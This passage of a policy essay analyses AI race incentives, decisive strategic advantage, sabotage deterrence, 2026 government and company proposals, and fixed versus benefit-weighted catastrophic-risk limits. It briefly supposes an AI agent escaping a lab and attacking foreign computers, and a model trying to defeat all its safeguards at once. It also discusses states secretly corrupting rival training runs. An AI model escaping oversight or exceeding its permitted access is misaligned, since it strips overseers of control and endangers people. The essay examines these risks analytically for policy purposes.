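Members also have to notice cheating in time. Fudenberg and Koh find that in the middle range of risk, where companies may either race or hold back, the threat of a renewed race can keep both holding back if each soon sees what the other has built. If a company can develop models in secret for long enough, the lead it gains outweighs the punishment of a renewed race. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) consider a different bargain, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of pre-eminence are high, this bargain prevents a race only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

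Developers sometimes slow down on their own. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Such short delays are compatible with a high cutoff for acceptable risk. If a developer has a 20% chance of being beaten each year, its chance of being beaten during a six-week delay is only about 2.5%. A developer facing a 20% risk of catastrophe would benefit from the delay if it cut that risk by a little over two percentage points, even if losing the race meant losing everything. A delay of several years would be a much stronger sign of caution.

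Sharing and agreements work less well when the prize is power over others, because a winner can't share power as it could share profits without giving up its advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind a rival state.

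## National AI projects and the pursuit of decisive strategic advantage

A state that loses an AI race could lose its present wealth, security and independence as well as the prize if the winner gets far enough ahead. Researchers call a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals a decisive strategic advantage.

### From *Superintelligence* to a national project

Bostrom popularized the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he asked whether a single AI project could get far enough ahead to control the world. His answer depends on how long it takes to get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In past races for strategic technologies, the runner-up was usually between a few months and a few years behind. The Soviet Union, for example, tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States. If the transition to superintelligence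 takes days or weeks, the leader will probably finish it before anyone else begins, but if it takes decades, rivals have time to catch up.

Bostrom noted that the United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to take over the world. He thought human leaders might hold back from domination partly because their utility is bounded, meaning that beyond some point more power adds little value for them.

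Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in a 2020 draft that richer societies would spend more on safety. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argued for a national AI project. He expected superintelligence to compress decades of military research into a few years, so that a lead of a year or two could matter as much as the technological gap in the 1991 Gulf War. He thought the leading country might even overcome nuclear deterrence, for instance by using better sensors to find submarines. He predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

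In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. President Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

### Why the fear of losing everything makes waiting expensive

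Suppose a state values winning the AI race at 100, its present position at 50 and a catastrophe at 0. Launching its system today carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, so launching is worth 80 on average. A year of safety work would cut the risk to 18%, but a rival has a 20% chance of winning during that year.

| If the rival wins, the state | Value of losing | Launch now | Wait a year | Acceptable risk |
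|---|---|---|---|---|
| shares in the benefits | 75 | 80 | 80.6 | 17% |
| stays where it is today | 50 | 80 | 75.6 | 33% |
| loses half of what it has | 25 | 80 | 70.6 | 50% |
| loses everything | 0 | 80 | 65.6 | 67% |

A launch is worth 80 in every row because nobody can beat a state that has already launched. Only the value of waiting changes, falling by 15 from the first row to the last. A state can therefore become much more willing to gamble even if it expects no more from success.

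In the now-or-never choice, people who started out richer were more careful because they had more to lose by going ahead. In the last row of this table, the state's present wealth gives it no reason for caution, since a rival's victory would destroy that wealth just as a catastrophe would. Raising the present position from 50 to 90, or making victory ten times as valuable, leaves the acceptable risk at 67%. A growing advantage raises acceptable risk only until a rival's victory would leave the state with nothing.

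It is much less certain that losing would be that bad. A state whose nuclear submarines could still retaliate would keep most of its independence, and nobody knows whether superintelligence could find them all. Defeat may also be worse for a country's leaders than for its citizens. Germany and Japan lost completely in 1945, yet within a few decades most of their people were richer than before the war, while many of their wartime leaders had died or gone to prison. If defeat is worth 40 to ordinary citizens and 0 to their leaders, the highest risk of catastrophe the citizens would accept is 40%, and the highest the leaders would accept is 67%.

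Aschenbrenner also argued that getting ahead can improve safety, because a country with a comfortable lead can use some of it to make AI safe. A state that used a two-year lead for safety work could reduce a 20% risk to about 16% if the work removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year, or to 5% if it removed half. This is a sound reason to prefer a long lead to a short one. But if the state's advantage is decisive only because of the two-year lead, a state that uses all of that time for safety work will no longer have a decisive advantage when it launches.

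### The atmosphere and the Trinity test

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, began partly because scientists feared that Germany would build one first. At a Berkeley conference in the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. The heat from that reaction might ignite more air until the whole atmosphere had burned.

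Hans Bethe, another physicist at the conference, quickly worked out that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Such a fire could spread only if the fusing nitrogen released energy faster than the hot gas lost it as radiation. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the full calculation in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), a year after the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test. They found that the gas always lost energy faster than it gained it, but still recommended further work because the argument was complicated and lacked a good experimental basis.

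Arthur Compton, who led the project's laboratory in Chicago, later described the episode as a deliberate decision about acceptable risk. In his memoir *Atomic Quest* (1956), he recalled that J. Robert Oppenheimer, who went on to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, travelled to Michigan to tell him the news. They agreed that nobody should build the bomb unless the calculations firmly ruled out the danger. Compton wrote that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him for a 1959 magazine article, reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

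The three-in-a-million limit is hard to believe. Bethe insisted in 1976 that ignition was impossible and had never been a matter of probabilities, and the 1946 report compares rates of energy gain and loss without giving a probability. Robert Serber, who was also at the Berkeley conference, recalled in *The Los Alamos Primer* (1992) that Bethe had settled the question within hours. According to Serber, Oppenheimer made the mistake of mentioning it to Compton by telephone, and the question kept coming up because Compton would not keep quiet about it. The only evidence that anyone set such a limit is a magazine article published 14 years after the test. Compton's broader claim, that he took the danger seriously and wanted his colleagues to rule it out, is more credible because Serber's complaint supports it.

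If Compton remembered his attitude correctly, he did not let the fear of losing raise the risk he would accept. Suppose a month's delay gave Germany a 1% chance of winning the race, and a month of calculation would remove 99% of the danger. If a German victory was as bad as extinction, the timing rule gives a cutoff of 1%. To get Compton's limit of three in a million from the same rule, a German victory would have to be only 0.03% as bad as extinction. Someone who cared enormously about humanity's long future might think so, but Compton sounds more like someone who refused to weigh one risk against the other.

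Caution also did little to slow the work in 1942, because a few physicists could check the danger on paper while everyone else carried on. AI developers have no comparable calculation to settle whether a system will escape their control. Even good physicists could get such calculations wrong. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), cites the Castle Bravo test of 1954, which was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted because they had overlooked a reaction in the bomb's lithium.

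Fear of losing a race with Germany helped start the US atomic bomb project, but the project continued after Germany surrendered, and the United States tested the bomb at Trinity two months later.

### Why a race could defeat its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, accepts for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, and argues that this makes a race to build it self-defeating. If the United States were close to such an advantage, China would have strong reason to attack before the United States gained it. A hurried project would also be more likely to lose control of its AI. And a government powerful enough to dominate the world could dominate its own citizens, so a democracy that won the race might not remain a democracy.

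To illustrate these dangers, suppose the present position is still worth 50, and war, catastrophe and defeat are each worth 0. A state that races alone has a 20% risk of losing control of its AI and a 30% risk of provoking a war before it finishes. Victory is worth 85 instead of 100 because citizens might lose their freedom. Racing alone is then worth 80% × 70% × 85, or about 48. If both states race, each is half as likely to win as it would be racing alone.

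| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 50 | 0 |
| **State races** | 48 | 24 |

In a trust dilemma, each state does best if both hold back, but should race if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state would rather race whatever the other does, so it would want to break an agreement even if it knew its rival was keeping it. Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, which would mean that states could sustain an agreement if each could check on the other.

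The checks would need to be very reliable. With these numbers, a state should hold back only if it is more than 90% sure that its rival will too. If the dangers were great enough to lower the value of racing alone from 48 to 30, it would need to be only 43% sure.

A larger prize can undo the argument for holding back. If victory is worth twice as much, racing alone is worth about 95, and each state would rather race even if it fully trusts the other to hold back. Katzke and Futerman have a partial answer, which is that a more decisive advantage also gives the rival a stronger reason to attack. But in this example the risk of war would have to rise from 30% to more than 63% for holding back to be best again. Their reply is therefore weakest against people who expect an enormous gain from dominance and doubt that a rival would start a war over it.

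The argument also depends on both governments seeing the danger. A leader who puts the risk of losing control at 5% instead of 20% values racing alone at 57 and so prefers it to the status quo. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) contrasts Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, with President Xi Jinping, who has stressed that AI must develop under human control. Public remarks are poor evidence of what either man would do, but if their views do differ in this way, China could face a trust dilemma while the United States faces a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement would then also need penalties, because knowing that China was holding back would not be enough to restrain the United States.

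### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) argues that if one state tried to build an AI system that could dominate its rivals, they would try to stop it. They could spy on the project, secretly corrupt its training runs, attack the power stations that supply it and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Since each side can do this to the other, neither can expect a bid for dominance to succeed. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

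Sabotage requires very little trust, unlike an agreement. It could also make waiting safer, which would give a state less reason to hurry. If sabotage would stop three quarters of a rival's attempts, the yearly chance of being beaten falls from 20% to 5%, and the acceptable risk falls from 67% to 33%, even if the state would still lose everything if beaten. If it would stop 19 attempts in 20, the acceptable risk falls to 9%.

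Sabotage is harder to time than nuclear retaliation, which follows an attack that everyone can see. It has to come before the rival's system is finished, based on a guess about how capable that system will be. That guess is getting harder to make. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors. If a project can go from ordinary capabilities to a decisive advantage within months, using existing data centres, its rival may notice too late. A government that knows this may decide to strike early on weak evidence, which could start the war that deterrence was supposed to prevent.

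States would respond to the threat of sabotage by hiding and protecting their projects. A secret project is harder to sabotage but also harder for outside experts to inspect, so the risk of an accident may rise as the risk of sabotage falls. The threat is most useful while data centres are large, visible and vulnerable, and it gives governments a strong reason to make them smaller, better hidden and better protected.

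### What governments and companies proposed in 2026

In November 2026 Amodei wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and gave this as one reason against stopping or pausing AI. In the same essay he repeated his call for the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so he does not think the fear of losing justifies every risk.

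The two parts of Amodei's position fit together if export controls keep China far enough behind for American companies to slow down. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. But suppose the controls cut China's yearly chance of winning from 20% to 5% and raise the United States' from 20% to 35%. If the loser would lose everything, the risk that the United States should accept falls from 67% to 33%, while the risk that China should accept rises from 67% to 78%. China, which Amodei wants to coordinate with, would then have more reason to gamble, though the controls might also leave it less able to. His plan therefore depends heavily on how far ahead the United States really is.

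The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September covers safety inside each company that signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: controls on a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Basu reports that Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, and that Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start".

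The accord binds no government and no Chinese company, so it can't change what either country would lose by coming second. It could still lower the risk that developers accept by making safety work more productive. If better controls and audits doubled the rate of safety progress from 10% to 20% a year, the winner-take-all cutoff would fall from 67% to 50%. However, companies can abandon the accord as soon as they think a rival is catching up.

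The United States and China tried more directly to manage their rivalry during Xi's state visit to Washington a few days earlier. The official statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) announce a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments also planned to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). But the summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

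A hotline can prevent an accident from turning into a war. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese computers, for example, American officials could explain that nobody had ordered the attack. A hotline also gives governments a way to issue the warnings that deterrence by sabotage would require. It doesn't let either side inspect the other's projects, so it adds little to the confidence both sides need to resolve a trust dilemma.

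Making a race less likely to end in war could make racing more attractive. In the earlier example, if the risk of war falls from 30% to 20%, the value of racing alone rises from 48 to 54, which makes it better than holding back. This is a weak objection to a hotline, which mainly prevents wars that neither side wants and does little to protect a state that is openly trying to dominate the other. It would be a stronger objection to an agreement under which both sides promised to leave each other's data centres alone but put no limits on what they built there.

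Britain has made the most ambitious of these proposals. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), its central principle is that humans must always keep control of AI. It has four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
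- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Independent checks are the most important of the four guardrails for a national race. If inspectors could visit frontier projects in both countries, each government would have better evidence that the other was not rushing to gain dominance. The proposal currently covers how developers manage risk but does not limit how capable a country's AI may become. A state could meet all four guardrails and still build a system that gave it a decisive advantage, as long as its own officials controlled it.

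Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain also can't bring this about without the United States and China. The British government has decided to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That may make it easier for other countries to join, but if negotiations failed, Britain would have neither an agreement nor a law of its own.

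These measures would mainly manage the race. To lower the stakes of losing it, states would have to prevent anyone from gaining a decisive lead or protect what the loser has. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* takes the first approach. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips. The second approach is difficult because a state that has won may have no reason to keep its promises, and its decisive strategic advantage would by definition let it take away any protections the loser had.

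## The case for a fixed limit that benefits cannot raise

In the calculations so far, a large enough gain or a bad enough defeat could justify some chance of catastrophe. A fixed threshold limits risk regardless of the expected benefits. If the limit is 1% and a system carries a 2% risk, the developer has to make it safer or give it up, whether it expects the system to earn a billion dollars or to cure every disease. People can defend such a limit and still value the benefits. Much of their argument concerns who would weigh the benefits against the risk, and what would happen if those people got it wrong.

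### Why keep benefits out of the decision

Expected benefits are easy to exaggerate. Suppose the present is worth 90 and success would really be worth 100, so the now-or-never cutoff is 10%. A developer that convinces itself success is worth 180 raises the cutoff to 50%. Nobody can check the estimate of 180 before the launch, and the developer that produces it usually stands to profit from launching.

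Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that companies have a strong incentive to decide in hindsight that a risk was acceptable. They think setting the limit in advance may prevent this. A developer under a fixed limit gains nothing by exaggerating the benefits. They acknowledge that it has more reason to underestimate the risk. However, outsiders then have only the risk estimate to challenge, and not a doubtful benefit estimate as well.

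The people at risk have also not agreed to the bargain. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates industrial dangers, stresses in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) that individuals do not bear such risks of their own free will. A dam endangers the people who live near it, while people further away share the benefits. HSE estimates that five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend carries a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 100. A climber may think the pleasure is worth that risk, but this does not give anyone else the right to impose the same risk on the climber's neighbours.

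Also, if a limit is too loose and leads to extinction, nobody can correct the mistake, whereas regulators can loosen a limit that turns out to be too strict.

Finally, a limit that rises under pressure may not restrain anyone. Suppose a company starts with a limit of 1% and raises it by a quarter of its current value each time its expected profits double. No single change looks reckless, but after ten doublings the limit is above 9%. Competition makes this worse, since the timing rule for a winner-take-all race gave a cutoff of 67%.

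A fixed limit also changes how a developer responds to a larger prize. Suppose the prize is worth 1,000, the baseline is negligible and the system carries a 5% risk. A developer who is free to launch can expect 950, so cutting the risk to 1% adds only 40. A developer who may not launch above 1% gets nothing until it reaches that level, so the same safety work is worth 990. The larger the prize, the more this developer should spend on safety.

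The limit has to cover the total risk from all of a company's launches. A company that launches four systems a year, each with a 1% risk of catastrophe, would run about a 33% risk over ten years.

### Limits in other industries

US aviation rules are among the strictest. Koessler and colleagues cite a 1988 Federal Aviation Administration circular, under which failures that prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, an airliner flying 3,000 hours a year would go more than 300,000 years, on average, before such a failure. The limit does not rise for flights with greater benefits, such as carrying organs to a hospital.

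The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals set reactor risk relative to the other dangers people face. For someone living near a plant, the risk of sudden death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. Americans had roughly a 5-in-10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the goal was a yearly risk of at most about 1 in 2 million. A goal of this kind becomes stricter as other fatal accidents become rarer, but it does not loosen when electricity becomes more valuable.

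The British scheme makes the role of benefits explicit. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* divides risks into three bands.

| Yearly risk of death for one person | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons |
| Between that limit and 1 in a million | Tolerable if the operator has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
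| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

Costs count in the middle band, where an operator has to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Without this duty, a developer just below the ceiling could use every safety improvement to develop faster and keep its risk near the limit indefinitely.

HSE separately regards the risk from an industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This limit comes from a study of the chemical and fuel installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

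These limits are less rigid than they look. HSE calls them guidelines and admits that the limits on individual risk "rarely bite", because public concern often matters more and most industries are already well below them. In 1999/2000, the death rate in construction was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit for workers. HSE also notes that what people tolerate may differ in peace and war. The scheme has lasted, and in 2025 HSE said it had no intention of changing the principles, but the scheme is weak evidence that a limit would hold if an industry or government badly wanted to exceed it.

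An AI that killed everyone would expose each person to the same risk, so we can compare that risk directly with HSE's limit for individuals. The AI Futures Project's proposed cap of 1% a month comes to about 11% a year, more than 1,000 times HSE's ceiling for the public. Even the very cautious planner in Growiec and Prettner's model accepts a one-time risk of 0.28%, which is 28 times that ceiling in the year of the launch.

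The limit for large accidents is harder to apply. If the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 50 people becomes 1 in 800 billion a year for one that kills eight billion. Humanity has probably never been that safe, since Ord estimated in *The Precipice* that the risk of extinction from natural causes alone is about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 1 in a million a year. HSE intends the large-accident limit only for major industrial sites, and the individual limit is a better guide for AI.

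### What AI companies have promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. They also promised not to develop or deploy a system at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments contain no exception for especially valuable systems, so as written they come close to a fixed limit. However, each company chooses its own thresholds, and can define them by a model's capabilities, its safeguards or where people will use it, as well as by estimates of risk. Nothing stops a company from considering the benefits when it sets them.

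The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, has more detailed rules. A signatory must define tiers for each large-scale risk, based mainly on model capabilities, explain which tiers it considers acceptable, and include a safety margin for error. It may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The Code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe and leaves companies to justify their own criteria. A company therefore can't use benefits to excuse a risk it has already judged unacceptable, but it can consider them when deciding what "acceptable" means.

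Koessler and colleagues distinguish setting a limit from using it. They think regulators should always consider benefits when they set a limit, and that larger benefits can justify a higher one. They take the usual advice to ignore benefits once risk exceeds a ceiling to apply only when someone uses the limit. Road speed limits work this way. A government can weigh travel time against deaths when it chooses the limit, but a driver who is late for work can't claim an exemption. On this view, a larger prize could still raise the acceptable risk of AI, but only through an open revision of the limit. They would prefer regulators to make that decision, because regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies.

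Koessler and colleagues do not propose a numerical risk limit for AI, and they do not want such a limit to settle decisions by itself while estimates are so unreliable. For now they would use it mainly to help choose capability thresholds, which are the abilities at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, since rewritten, included early examples. Koessler and colleagues would even let a company keep a capability threshold that appears too risky if the capability brings substantial benefits. This is reasonable if the risk estimates are poor, but it lets benefits justify extra risk, which a fixed limit should prevent.

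For dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, they would usually limit marginal risk, the increase that a new system causes. But they also warn that if companies count their competitors' expected systems as part of the background risk, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to. Five companies could each add one percentage point of risk, all pass a 1% limit, and together add five points.

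### Limits on capability and speed

In November 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed new limits. OpenAI wants "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and wants developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

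OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity measures capability, and two models with the same score could carry very different risks if one had dangerous goals or weaker safeguards. The requirement to demonstrate safeguards is closer to a limit on risk, but OpenAI has not said what chance of failure would be low enough.

OpenAI's reasons for loosening the limits do not include larger benefits, and in this respect its proposal resembles a fixed threshold. Its case for a limit also goes beyond accidents. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the company's warning that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, write that they would rather never build superintelligence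 than surrender humanity's control over its future. Taken literally, this means that no benefit could make up for losing control. But it leaves open what chance of losing control they would accept, and someone could sincerely hold this view while running a 5% risk.

Constantin notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The Canadian writer Stephen Downes, commenting on OpenAI's post, called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His criticism is too harsh on the demand for safeguards, which could stop a launch if someone enforced it, but it raises a fair worry about limits that loosen as confidence in safety grows, because badly wanting to launch may make a company more confident that launching is safe.

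One of Amodei's five proposed principles for legislation is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop ever more capable successors without needing people. Slowing the growth of capability gives researchers more time to make each generation safe. If safety work halves the danger each year, taking two years instead of one to reach a given capability could cut the risk at that point from 20% to 10%. But if the risk would otherwise have been 60%, the same delay would leave it at 30%, and developers who had obeyed the speed limit could continue even though a limit on risk would have stopped them.

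Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) disputes Amodei's view that good engineering and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. If Mowshowitz is right, a company could follow every rule about capability and speed and still exceed any plausible limit on risk. The advantage of such rules is that inspectors can measure a model's abilities or the pace of development much more easily than the model's chance of causing a catastrophe.

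### Would any number be arbitrary?

Regulators disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in a million per year. Some of this 100,000-fold difference reflects different activities, but no formula explains all of it.

The exact limit matters little when the risk is far above every proposed limit. A 10% chance of extinction within a decade is about 1% a year. That is 100 times a limit of 1 in 10,000 and 10,000 times a limit of 1 in a million, so someone who believes the estimate should stop under either. Weighing benefits against risk also requires disputed numbers. In Jones's model of faster growth, the cutoff for acceptable risk is 35% if the curvature of utility is 1.01 and 4.9% if it is 2, and few voters could say which curvature they prefer.

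A more practical problem is deciding which dangers the limit covers. US rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers, including explosive debris and toxic gas. Regulators later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million, which left the total about the same. Without a limit on the total, an AI developer could split one danger into ten categories, meet a 0.1% limit in each, and still run a total risk of about 1%.

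### Can anyone measure the risk?

Koessler and colleagues consider this the main objection to risk thresholds. Aviation engineers can support a figure of one in a billion by combining the failure rates of parts they have tested, rather than by observing a billion hours of flight. If a plane has three independent control systems, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, all three will fail together in about one hour in a billion. AI safeguards may not be independent, because a model attempting to escape could try to defeat all of them at once. OpenAI says aviation's rigour is hard to match because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

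Weighing benefits has this problem too, since it requires the same estimate of risk plus an estimate of the benefits. A strict limit can require less precision. If experts' estimates run from 1% to 30%, the risk is clearly above a limit of 0.01% even though nobody knows the true figure, but it may or may not be above a limit of 10%. The difficulty returns once systems are much safer, because nobody could reliably tell a risk of 0.02% from one of 0.005%.

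Regulators can also make developers prove that a system is safe enough, for example by requiring the safety cases that OpenAI wants for major training runs. To discourage artificially low risk estimates, Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors or asking different people to judge separate steps towards a disaster. One assessor might estimate how much a model helps someone acquire a biological weapon, and another how much it helps them release it.

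Britain has sometimes banned a hazard without waiting for a precise probability. HSE describes a few processes that were so dangerous and hard to control that no safeguard inspired confidence. One was the use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, which Britain banned in 1967. A similar rule for AI would probably stop frontier development today, because no developer could show that its risk was below 1 in 10,000 a year. Anyone who supports such a limit is in effect supporting a ban until the evidence improves, and should defend it as a ban.

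### The harm of not building

A fixed limit can lead to deaths by delaying superintelligence. Suppose a superintelligence carries a 1% risk of killing everyone, the limit is 0.1%, and safety work halves the risk each year. Reaching the limit takes 3.3 years, during which about 200 million people die. The lower risk saves a little over 70 million people on average. If superintelligence would have prevented those 200 million deaths, the limit does more harm than good for people alive today.

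This is a serious objection, but its strength depends on assumptions that favour haste. Superintelligence would not start saving everyone on its first day, and weaker AI could provide some of the same medicine in the meantime. In this example, treating extinction as three times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive would also be enough to answer the objection, and that is a modest weight to give all future generations.

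How long people would have to wait depends mostly on how fast safety improves. The table shows how long it takes to reduce a 20% risk to various limits.

| Limit | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28 years | 4.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 0.1% | 50 years | 7.6 years | 2.3 years |
| 0.01% | 72 years | 11 years | 3.3 years |

Each tenfold tightening of the limit delays the launch by the same number of years. If safety work goes well, even a very strict limit delays the benefits by only a few years. But if it goes badly, most people alive today would die before the launch, which gives those who care mainly about present people a strong reason to reject the limit.

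A fixed limit gives up the most if the choice really is now or never. With a baseline of 50 and a prize that brings the value of success to 1,000, refusing a 3% risk gives up an expected gain of 920. Under HSE's scheme, this might count as an exceptional reason to break the limit, as it might if only a superintelligence could stop an asteroid about to hit the Earth. But developers in a race also tend to believe that their chance will not come again, so if a fixed limit allows exceptions, somebody who does not stand to win the race should decide whether to grant one.

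## The case for weighing catastrophic risk against benefits

A fixed threshold sets the same risk limit for a toy as for a cure. Suppose the present is worth 90, a new toy would raise that to 90.09, and a cure would raise it to 100. By the now-or-never formula, the toy justifies a risk of at most 0.1% and the cure a risk of up to 10%. Under a fixed threshold of 1%, a developer could release the toy at a risk of 0.9%, although people would lose far more on average than the toy is worth to them. But it could not release the cure at a risk of 2%, although people would gain from it on average. A benefit-weighted threshold would block the toy and allow the cure at those risks.

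Refusing a technology can also kill people, and these deaths are easy to overlook. Families know whom to blame when a product kills someone, but they usually never find out when an unapproved product would have saved someone. Regulators who hear only from families who blame a product are likely to be too cautious, so people who favor weighing risks against benefits want regulators to count both kinds of death.

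### How drug regulators weigh benefit and risk

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) weighs a new medicine's risks against its benefits and sets no maximum risk of death. Its reviewers consider how serious the disease is, what other treatments exist, how well the drug works, what harm it does and whether doctors can manage that harm. In 1987 the FDA approved AZT, the first drug against AIDS, although about a fifth of the patients who took it in the main trial needed repeated blood transfusions, a side effect that would be unacceptable in a headache pill. In the same trial, 19 patients on a placebo died, compared with one on AZT.

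The acceptable level of risk also depends on how much harm people face without the product. In 1999 the maker of RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea, withdrew it in the United States because it caused a bowel obstruction in roughly 1 baby in 10,000. This was reasonable for Americans, because the virus killed only a few dozen of their children a year. But it killed about half a million children a year elsewhere, mostly in poor countries. The vaccine never went into general use there, so a risk limit suited to people with good hospitals probably led to many deaths where such care was lacking.

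Patients mostly take these risks for their own benefit, and they can refuse. The oral polio vaccine is a closer parallel to AI because it contains a weakened live virus that can spread to other people. In the 1980s and 1990s it paralysed about eight Americans a year, some of whom had caught the virus from a vaccinated child. Health officials accepted this for years because the vaccine also protected people who never took it. But wild polio had stopped spreading in the United States in 1979, and a safer injected vaccine was available, so the country switched to it in 2000. Weighing risks against benefits can therefore account for bystanders, and it can lead to a very strict standard once a safer way to get the same benefit exists.

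The same test would be demanding for AI. If success is worth 100 and the present is worth 90, but weaker, safer systems could raise the present's value to 98, building the more dangerous system would justify at most a 2% risk of catastrophe.

Medicine also has advantages that AI developers lack. If 3,000 people take a drug in a trial and nobody dies, researchers can be fairly confident that the risk of death is below 1 in 1,000. Nobody can run such a trial for human extinction, or withdraw a system after it has escaped. A drug company also has to persuade a regulator that the benefits justify the risks, whereas AI companies mostly decide this for themselves.

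### From a limit on risk to a weighing of benefits

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has moved from limiting risk towards openly weighing it against benefits. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023, before any other company had such a framework. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

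In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models unless its safeguards would keep risks "below acceptable levels". For example, once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, Anthropic had to strengthen its safeguards against misuse and theft. If it could provide neither these safeguards nor an equivalent, it would have to withdraw or delete the model. It would also pause training equally capable models until its security was good enough.

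Anthropic wrote that it had already weighed the risks and benefits of frontier development when it chose the safeguards in this scheme. But it could not use a particular model's benefits to justify a missing safeguard. Koessler and colleagues recommend this arrangement, though with regulators setting the limit.

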